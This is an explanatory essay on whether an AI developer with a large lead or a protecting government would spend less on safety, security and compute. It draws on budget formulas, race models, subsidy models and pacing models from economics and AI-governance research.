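# Would an AI developer with a decisive lead, or a powerful protector, spend less on safety, security and compute?

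## The question and a simple budget model

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They buy very large amounts of computing power (compute), and they also pay for work that keeps their models from causing harm (safety) and from being stolen (security). How much a developer spends on each depends partly on its rivals, and much of the writing on AI competition deals with developers that are closely matched. A developer would face less outside pressure if it were far ahead of all the others, or if a stronger party, such as a government, shielded it from attack or from losses. The question is whether that developer would rationally spend less on safety, security and compute.

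Several writers expect a lead to make a developer more careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that every month of lead matters for safety because a tight race brings the greatest risks. A developer far ahead also has less fear that a rival could win and turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, a fear that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says might drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

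But rivals also give a developer reasons to take care, because customers can leave after an accident. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI systems, according to Wang and Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). A developer without serious rivals would keep most of its customers even if its systems were less reliable and secure. A government that pays for the damage also reduces the developer's financial reason to be careful. And a developer that buys chips mainly to stay ahead might buy fewer once nobody can catch up.

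### Terms

A lead is how far a developer's capability is ahead of its nearest rival's, measured in months or in a model's units. Most leads are temporary. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages that turn an early lead into lasting economic dominance. A decisive capability is stronger than either, because it lets its holder prevail over all rivals if it chooses to, so that they can no longer catch up against its will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term, "decisive strategic advantage", requires even more, a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

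Safety spending covers the money, staff and compute that a developer uses to keep its own systems from causing harm. Security spending keeps outsiders and insiders from stealing, copying or sabotaging those systems. Compute spending goes on chips, data centres and power. These categories overlap a little, because safety research also runs on chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. The research share is the part that goes to building stronger models. Gan cites estimates that this share was about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025, though these figures include some safety work.

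Outside protection means that a stronger party defends a developer or a state, or promises to cover the protected party's losses. Throughout, "rational" describes a choice that serves the developer's own expected payoff, even if that choice is bad for everybody else.

### One developer's budget

Suppose a developer must choose its safety spending, s, in billions of dollars. Without any safety work the probability of a disaster is D. Each billion shrinks that probability by a constant proportion, which the number k sets, so that after spending s the probability is D·exp(−ks). If the disaster happens, the developer loses L. This is its private stake, the part of the possible loss that falls on the developer itself and not on others. Finally, a dollar of safety work costs the developer p dollars. If money is the only cost, p is 1. If the work also delays the next model and lets rivals gain ground,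 p is higher. The developer picks s to make the sum of its expected loss and its costs as small as possible:

D·exp(−ks)·L + p·s

Spending should rise until one more dollar of safety work saves exactly as much expected loss as it costs. The saving from one more dollar is kDL·exp(−ks). Setting this equal to p and solving for s gives

s = (1/k)·ln(kDL/p)

The numbers below are invented, only to show how the formula behaves. Let D be 0.2, k be 0.5 per billion dollars, L be $500bn and p be 1. The first billion then cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to about 12%, which is worth $39bn to the developer. Each further billion reduces the chance by less, and the ninth is worth only about $0.7bn, less than it costs. The best amount to spend is $7.8bn. The table compares this base case with three others, each of which changes one number.

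| Case | Change | Best safety spending | Chance of disaster that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | none | $7.8bn | 0.4% |
| A protector covers 80% of the loss | L falls to $100bn | $4.6bn | 2% |
| The private stake quadruples | L rises to $2,000bn | $10.6bn | 0.1% |
| Racing makes safety work dearer | p rises to 5 | $4.6bn | 2% |

A lead affects safety spending mainly by lowering p. If each dollar of safety work costs a developer in a close race four more in lost ground, it spends $4.6bn on that work. A developer far ahead, with no ground to lose, spends $7.8bn. Some evidence suggests that developers do lose ground by spending on safety. Anthropic's prospectus, as Wang and Soni describe it, ties revenue to a steady run of new models and presents safety as competing with compute and talent for limited funds. Amodei has also written that Anthropic at many points gave up revenue or "substantial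 chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with some scepticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither statement gives a value for p, and both come from a company with an interest in looking responsible.

A lead may also raise L, because a leading company has more to lose. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice that of its previous private funding round. But a lead could lower L for smaller accidents, where the main loss is customers leaving, because a runaway leader's customers have no equally good alternative.

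Outside protection reduces spending. It lowers L if the protector promises to pay, and it lowers D if the protector does some of the protecting itself. For a given k, the developer's spending depends only on the ratio DL/p and rises with it. If a lead cuts p from 5 to 1 and comes with a guarantee for 80% of the loss, the developer still spends $4.6bn, as it did in the race. It would spend more than that with a smaller guarantee and less with a larger one. A developer that has the same 80% guarantee but is still racing spends only $1.4bn and is left with a 10% chance of disaster.

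How long a lead lasts also matters. A developer can use up a temporary lead. Each month it gives to safety brings the nearest rival a month closer, so p rises as the lead shrinks. If the developer holds a decisive capability, rivals cannot catch up against its will, and p can stay near 1 permanently.

### Three ways of spending less

The same $3.2bn cut, from $7.8bn to $4.6bn, can be harmless or dangerous depending on what caused it. If a government guards a developer's data centres and tests its models so well that D falls by 80%, from 0.2 to 0.04, the developer's best spending falls to $4.6bn. It falls by the same amount when a government covers 80% of the loss, but here the remaining chance of disaster is 0.4%, the same as in the base case. This is substitution, which means spending less on one form of protection because another now does the same job. In this model the substitution is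 complete, so the government's effort saves the developer money but adds no safety until the developer's own spending reaches zero. A different curve for the returns to safety work would give a less extreme result.

When the government covers the loss instead, nobody does the missing work and the chance of disaster rises fivefold, to 2%. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Insurance does not always cause it. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed in 1972 that the effect depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care its customer takes (the blog Healthcare Economist summarises their argument). If the insurer can, and charges careful customers less, the customer still has a reason to be careful. If it cannot, insurance usually discourages care. A government guarantee is therefore less likely to make a developer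 careless if the government also inspects the developer's safety work.

A developer free-rides when it spends less on a protection because someone else pays for it and the developer benefits too. If a rival publishes $3bn worth of safety research that works just as well on the developer's models, the developer can cut its own budget by $3bn and be just as safe as before. Two developers may then each wait for the other to pay.

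### How far to trust the formula

We can check the arithmetic against earlier work on computer security. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best security budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss a firm would otherwise expect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to controls on AI agents. The budget model stays within the same limit. In the base case, the developer expects to lose $100bn without safety work and spends 7.8% of that. The share is 23% when a protector covers most of the loss and under 3% when the stake quadruples, so a bigger stake increases spending but reduces it as a fraction of what is at risk.

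The formula also has a floor. If kDL is no larger than p, even the first dollar of safety work costs at least as much as it saves, so the best amount is zero. With the base numbers, this happens once the private stake falls to $10bn, or to $50bn in the race with p at 5. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar floor for firms that deploy AI and must defend it. In its model, the stakes are the size of a breach loss multiplied by the system's capability. Defence per unit of deployed AI is the square root of the stakes minus one, or zero if the stakes are one or less. Raising the stakes from 4 to 16 therefore triples the defence. In the budget model, spending rises with the logarithm of the stakes, which is slower once spending is well above zero, so the direction of the response is more certain than its size.

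Security spending fits the same formula if D is the chance of a theft and L is the resulting loss. A lead can raise both, since a model far ahead of the rest is more worth stealing. Compute spending fits the formula badly because chips earn revenue, speed up research and run safety experiments, so a leader that wants fewer of them for one purpose may want more for another. The leader may also be unable to cut compute spending quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a report that Anthropic owes around $450bn under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel.

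### Amounts, shares and time

Whether a developer "spends less" on safety can depend on whether spending is measured as an amount or as a share of the total. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% for safety is twice as much compute after half a year. A developer that halved the share over a year would still double the amount. The budget model gives the amount. Suppose the private stake quadruples, and the developer's whole budget grows with it from $40bn to $160bn. Safety spending rises from $7.8bn to $10.6bn, while its share of the budget drops from about 20% to under 7%.

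Most public figures are shares rather than dollar amounts. Anthropic began publishing how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Safety work took around 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company calls these estimates conservative and says some safety research needs people more than chips. It gave investors no dollar figure for safety spending. The invented numbers fit a real company only loosely. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65bn, including $7.33bn for compute, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the invented safety budget of $7.8bn would have been more than 60% of the total.

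Time, as well as spending, can make a developer safer. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding capability back so that safety can keep up. Amodei argues for pacing because investment in risk prevention also needs time to work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and accumulates month by month. On that assumption, a leader could slow down, keep its safety budget the same and still become safer.

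Models that include time replace the single probability D with a hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan converts a hazard of 1% a month for a year into a total probability of about 11%. The invented D of 20% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.9% a month for a year.

The budget model also leaves out rivals' decisions, which affect p. If everyone else slows down, a developer loses little ground by doing the same. But universal racing can be an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing its choice alone, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not pace the frontier on its own. Researchers use formal race models to work out when this deadlock holds and how a lead changes it.

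### Private and social loss

L is the developer's own loss, which in a large disaster is a small part of the total because a company cannot lose more than it has. Mowshowitz, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, writes that if AI kills everyone "the stock and the bond perform identically". In that case the people who run the developer would die too, and they may also care about other people's lives. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and note that firms would find it easier to pace if they counted some of society's losses.

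Part of the gap arises because developers ignore each other's losses. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys every developer's stake, but each counts only its own. With three developers whose stakes are $500bn each, the budget formula recommends $7.8bn to a developer that counts only its own stake and $10.0bn to one that counts all three. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same gap in the decision to deploy. With two developers, one that fully counts its own expected ruin still deploys too early, because society's loss from ruin is twice its own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows a similar problem with ordinary faults such as toxic output or bad advice. A company selling a model to other firms may invest too little in its safety, since part of the benefit goes to those firms and their customers. A leader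 that had absorbed or outlasted all its rivals would count the whole industry's stake as its own, but would still leave out the public's stake.

The public's share is by far the largest. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of the scenarios considered it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year to reduce the risk from AI, even with no value placed on future generations. In an early draft, Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. For a disaster that killed all roughly 340 million people in the United States, L would be about $3,400 trillion, and the budget formula would give $25.5bn. That is only a little over three times the developer's $7.8bn, because the formula assumes that another $1.4bn can always halve the risk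 again. A developer that stops at $7.8bn has cut its own expected loss to $2bn and has no selfish reason to spend more, but the remaining 0.4% chance of disaster is an expected loss of about $13.6 trillion to the country.

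## One-shot race models: whether a larger lead buys more safety

The budget model took the price of safety work, p, as given, although much of that price depends on what rivals do. Race models are meant to explain it. In the simplest ones, all developers choose between speed and safety once, at the same time. In most of these models, a developer with a large enough lead takes more care than one in a close race. A small lead has this effect less reliably, and even the effect of a large lead depends on the price of safety work and who suffers from a disaster.

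### How a known lead sets the leader's safety

Most later work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level alone then determines the risk. If it is 0.6, there is a 60% chance that the AI works as intended and a 40% chance that it causes a disaster.

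Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the gap between the leader and the second team, and let S be the leader's safety. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below S − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under S − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)S. It therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

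S − Δ ≤ (1 − e)S

which simplifies to S ≤ Δ/e. Above this limit, the second team would gain by overtaking. Below it, the leader wins anyway and only adds to its own risk. So the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At e = 0.5, the same gap gives safety of 0.6. The second team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it can expect a payoff of 0.3 (half of 0.6) by doing nothing. The leader chooses full safety when its lead is at least e.

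In this model, a capability lead of 1 means that the leader can take every precaution and still tie with a rival that takes none. Nobody has measured a real developer's lead this way, so the formula gives the direction of a lead's effect on safety, but its results can't be converted into months.

Leads of that size are also rare in the model. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the top team leads the second by an average of 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five. With enmity at e = 1, the average risk of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity reduces these risks to 42% and 67%.

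Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and e = 1, each then chooses a safety level of 0.5. When capabilities are known, the leader chooses a higher level only if its lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it knows that its rival is close and takes fewer precautions. A large lead therefore makes the leader more careful only if the leader knows about it.

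The same lead can result in more safety if losing is less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which all firms pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner donates half, and every firm values donated money at 60% of money it keeps. At e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.3 then raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48, because the second firm gets something even if it loses.

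In reality the better team does not always win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model, with the formula Δ/e as the special case without luck. More luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners is less certain to win it, but it also makes a given lead less secure. Gan's model also includes luck, and in its baseline a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% probability of winning the commercial prize.

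Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a state that loses the race may have run dangerous tests. Both states then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner can cause a disaster, if the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Even a careful leader may therefore be exposed to a careless laggard.

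### Giving one developer a lead through cheap compute

*Racing to the Precipice* takes the teams' leads as given. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask what happens if a government or a cloud company creates a lead by selling compute more cheaply to one developer. This is close to the case of a developer with a powerful protector.

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Safety improves with the compute spent on it but may become harder to achieve as performance rises, and θ (theta) measures how much harder. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. A disaster cancels the prize, and every developer also loses an amount d.

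If d is above zero, a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised one no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. The subsidised developer then has a lower research share, as the previous section called it, but does not necessarily buy less compute overall.

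A smaller subsidy can reduce safety. In a typical case with identical developers, making compute cheaper for one of them first lowers safety and raises it only when the price becomes very low. Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that already turns compute into performance more efficiently than its rival. If θ is low, helping this developer is worse for safety than helping the rival, because the larger gap pushes the rival to cut corners. If θ is moderately high, helping the stronger developer is best because it reduces the competitive pressure on that developer. If θ is very high, the safest policy in their example is to subsidise nobody. They checked these results by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them in general.

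The subsidy also both gives the developer a lead and lowers the price of safety. An invented example based on the model's equations separates the two effects. Suppose a developer is already certain to win and its performance is fixed. A safe win is worth 1 to it, d is also 1, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are ten times the square root of the compute it spends on safety. With the lead but no subsidy, it pays a compute price of 1 and stops buying safety compute when the risk is still 20%. If the subsidy cuts the price to 0.01, the developer buys about 27 times as much safety compute and the risk falls to about 5%, while its spending on safety falls by almost three quarters.

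Jensen and colleagues note that the result about large subsidies also assumes that the prize has a fixed size and that performance only helps to win it. If a developer also values having advanced AI sooner, it still has a reason to hurry after its rivals drop out, and the result no longer strictly holds. AI companies earn money from better models, so this assumption probably fails to some extent in practice.

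### Fewer developers, and richer ones

A government could also reduce competition by merging developers, or support all of them instead of one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

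In the model, each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even after counting the risk, as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can invest in safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Government support could therefore reduce risk in a concentrated industry and increase it in a crowded one. However, this result is about resources given to all firms, and support for the leader alone is closer to the subsidy that Jensen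 and colleagues study.

Gan, using different assumptions, also finds that catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of labs grows. A lab's compute doesn't change when others enter, and every lab reserves 5% of it for safety, so a lab can be more careful only by doing less capability research. Each lab spends 11% of its compute on this research when two are racing, 50% when there are three and 95%, the maximum, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%. These figures depend on the scenario Gan chose. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend 50%.

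Both models concern the number of competitors and do not vary the distance between them. A leader with two distant rivals might behave like a firm in a smaller market, but neither model shows that.

### A frontrunner that can pause

A leader might also pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would serve the leader's own interest. In its model, a frontrunner state and a laggard state each choose once between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses runs no such risk but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be larger than 1.

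The frontrunner pauses if C is above a threshold that falls as its lead grows. A state with a large lead has little to gain from extra speed, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard's threshold rises as the gap widens, because racing is its main chance of catching up. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the paper). The last column shows what happens if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

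| Lead | Frontrunner joins a pause if C is above | Frontrunner pauses alone if C is above | Laggard joins a pause if C is above | Stable outcome at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | Both race |
| 0.3 | any value | any value | 3.9 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |

At C = 2, a small lead is worse than none. Two equal states can settle on a joint pause, although they may race if they do not trust each other. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, and the frontrunner's lead is too small for it to pause alone, so both race. With a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner is far enough ahead to pause alone. The laggard still has about an 18% chance of winning, and 15% of such wins end in catastrophe, so the total risk of catastrophe is about 2.7%, compared with 15% when both race.

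This is consistent with the finding that small subsidies can do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another model, by Stafford and others, in which a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. In all three cases, a laggard that still has some chance of winning can undo part of the benefit of the leader's caution. Models by Fudenberg and Koh and others also let rivals respond over time.

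The frontrunner's willingness to pause depends partly on how the model defines a moratorium. A moratorium makes the technology perfectly safe, and a state that pauses can still win the whole prize, so pausing only lowers its chance of winning. That is why the frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 pauses even when C is zero and a catastrophe destroys only the prize. If pausing also reduced its prize by 12%, for example by delaying income, that frontrunner would race at C = 0 when the laggard had paused. It would still pause at C = 2, because it would have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

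### When safety costs money and others bear the harm

*Racing to the Precipice* makes two assumptions that make a leader more likely to be careful. The first is that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the winner whose choices caused it. The second is that safety precautions only slow a team down, so a leader that is far enough ahead can take them without losing the race.

Relaxing the first assumption alone weakens the result but does not overturn it. Suppose a disaster leaves every team with a quarter of the prize instead of nothing, because outsiders bear more of the harm. Cutting corners is then less dangerous for the second team, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5 has to lower its safety from 0.6 to 0.45 to stay ahead. But a leader with a lead of at least two thirds still chooses full safety, because it would lose something in a disaster and can avoid one without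 giving anything up.

In the budget formula, a lead lowers the price of safety, p, from 5 to 1 but not to zero, because the developer still has to pay for the safety work itself. At the best level of spending, the remaining chance of disaster is p/(kL), where L is the developer's private stake. This risk would disappear if p could fall to zero, however small the stake. With p at 1, the leader stops spending while some risk remains, and the smaller its stake, the more risk remains.

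The next table uses the invented numbers of the base case (D = 0.2 and k = 0.5 per billion dollars) and an assumed total harm of $500bn from a disaster. Only the part of that harm that falls on the developer changes.

| Part of the harm that falls on the developer | Spending and remaining risk in a close race | Spending and remaining risk with a secure lead |
|---|---|---|
| All ($500bn) | $4.6bn, 2% | $7.8bn, 0.4% |
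| One tenth ($50bn) | nothing, 20% | $3.2bn, 4% |
| One hundredth ($5bn) | nothing, 20% | nothing, 20% |

A lead never reduces safety spending here, because it lowers p without changing the stake. In the middle row, the developer does no safety work without a lead and a substantial amount with one. But when less than 2% of the harm falls on the developer, its stake is under $10bn, and the formula gives zero safety spending however large the lead.

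In the formula, the leader's safety spending depends on the size of its private stake in dollars, not on that stake's share of the total harm. If a disaster would destroy a secure leader's $500bn company, the leader has reason to spend $7.8bn on safety, even if the public would lose a thousand times as much. It has far less reason to prevent harm that it would survive, such as fraud or cyberattacks whose losses fall on other people. These models therefore support the claim that a lead increases safety spending mainly for disasters that would ruin the leader too.

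In Gan's model, three labs slow down greatly when the prize no longer depends on who arrives first, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff would lower it further, to 6%, because each lab acting alone still ignores the others' stakes. Even that rule leaves out the stakes of everyone outside the labs.

Liability could make a leader bear more of the cost of harm to outsiders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. In the table, making the developer pay for a tenth of the harm instead of a hundredth would raise a secure leader's safety spending from nothing to $3.2bn, but a developer in a close race would still spend nothing.

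## Race models over time: when a leader slows down and when it presses on

A real leader can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again, but its lead shrinks while it waits. One-shot models leave this out, while models of the race over time include it. In the latter, a leader slows down if the danger is great enough, or if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. The size of the lead has less consistent effects. In one model, a larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait. In another, a very long lead makes it more willing, but a lead of one year makes little difference.

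### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to gain capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Nobody faces any risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a shared hazard, which can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing does not end the danger at once, because the firm's existing models are still above the threshold.

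A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, while its rival's progress shrinks them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Pacing here means that both firms stay on the threshold and advance at speed g. They therefore run no risk, but their profits grow only at rate g(α − β).

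Which outcome is stable depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the effective hazard. The last column gives these cutoffs for the paper's example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What is stable | In the example |
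|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. When both race, each advances faster by 1 − g, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, racing pays better even for the two firms jointly, and pacing cannot last.

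The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races regardless of what the leader does. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth and the rival gives up nothing, so the leader slows down only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that loss. A firm that is behind can't reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each may race because it expects the other to. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. However, firms in this model cannot reach the threshold sooner by spending money. The model therefore shows when a leader would give safety more time, but not whether it would also pay for more safety work.

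### What the leader does with its lead

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader picks a distance above the threshold, races until it reaches that distance, and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. It slows down immediately if the distance is zero and never slows down if the distance is infinite. If the leader is already on the threshold, it can advance at speed g and stay safe. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both pace. The leader therefore gives up its whole lead, whereas the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model can pause and still win.

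Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the rival does after catching up. In the paper's example, r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the two cutoffs. The leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces while its rival races, the gap shrinks at a speed of 0.5 and closes after 0.2 units of time.

Payoffs are multiples of the leader's initial profit rate. While the leader paces, its discounted profits shrink at a rate of 3 (3 from discounting, plus 1 from the rival's progress, minus 1 from its own). It earns (1 − exp(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504 before the rival catches up, when its discounted profit rate is 0.5488 times its initial level.

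Suppose the rival never stops racing. The leader has to race again once the firms are level, and a race from that point is worth 0.3448. By slowing down first, the leader gets

0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396

which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing all along. It therefore presses on.

If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the result changes. Pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the leader gets 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.370, about 7% more than by racing. With the same lead and the same hazard, a leader may therefore slow down or press on, depending on what it expects its rival to do.

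If the effective hazard were 1.1, the leader would not need the rival's cooperation to gain from slowing down. Slowing down until the rival caught up would be worth 0.3274 even if both firms raced afterwards, compared with 0.3226 for racing.

### Why a larger lead can make waiting less attractive

Fudenberg and Koh prove that a larger lead never makes the leader pause when it would otherwise race. By the paper's formulas, a leader on the threshold in the example waits for its rival if its lead is below about 0.29 and it expects the rival to pace afterwards, but races if its lead is larger.

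This is because the lead itself earns money. A leader keeps its advantage if it races and loses all of it if it waits. A larger lead also takes longer to close, which postpones the benefits of pacing together. In the Δ/e result of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, any lead large enough to win earns the same prize, so the leader can use the rest of its lead for safety without losing the prize. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

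Fudenberg and Koh do not model a decisive capability, since a rival that keeps racing can always catch up with a leader that waits. Changing the example so that the rival can never advance shows what such a capability might do. The leader's profits then grow at rate 2 if it races and at rate 1 if it paces. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, racing is worth 1/(3 − 2 + 0.9) = 0.53 and pacing is worth 1/(3 − 1) = 0.50, so the leader races. It would pace only if the hazard were above 1.0. Two level firms could have agreed to pace at a hazard of 0.9, but this leader has more to gain from speed because no rival's progress cancels part of its own.

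The leader also presses on if safety is far behind. The longer the threshold takes to catch up, the more growth the leader gives up by pausing, and its existing models remain dangerous throughout the pause. If the gap is large enough, the leader loses more than it gains by pausing, so it races forever even in the pacing equilibrium. A leader therefore has the strongest reason to slow down early, before its models are far above the threshold. Some leaders above the threshold race a little further before pausing.

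*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, more pessimistically, that a greater shared danger does not slow the race at all. In its model, a player that waits expects its rival to deploy instead and expose everyone to the same catastrophe. The possible loss is the same whether the player waits or deploys, so it does not affect the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down does reduce the danger, because for a while nobody else is capable enough to cause a disaster. The two conclusions differ largely because only Fudenberg and Koh's leader is far enough ahead for its own restraint to make everyone safer for some time.

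In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower always races, but a real follower might prefer to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay deploying AI to learn from a rival's experience. A follower that waited would put less pressure on the leader.

### Rivals that cannot see each other's progress

AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. Profits and risk also begin at deployment. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can then race in secret for L units of time and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond.

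Pacing fails however short the lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive a lag of any length if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the example's profits and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time, enough to build a secret lead of about 0.3. The units are abstract, so this number cannot be converted into a deadline for disclosure. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

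Visibility also matters if stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that face danger only from developing new technology, so stopping ends the risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it believed its rival was about to stop. These two limits coincide if a rival's progress does not change the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, as with the exponential profits above. Competition between firms that see each other stop then adds no danger beyond what a monopolist would accept.

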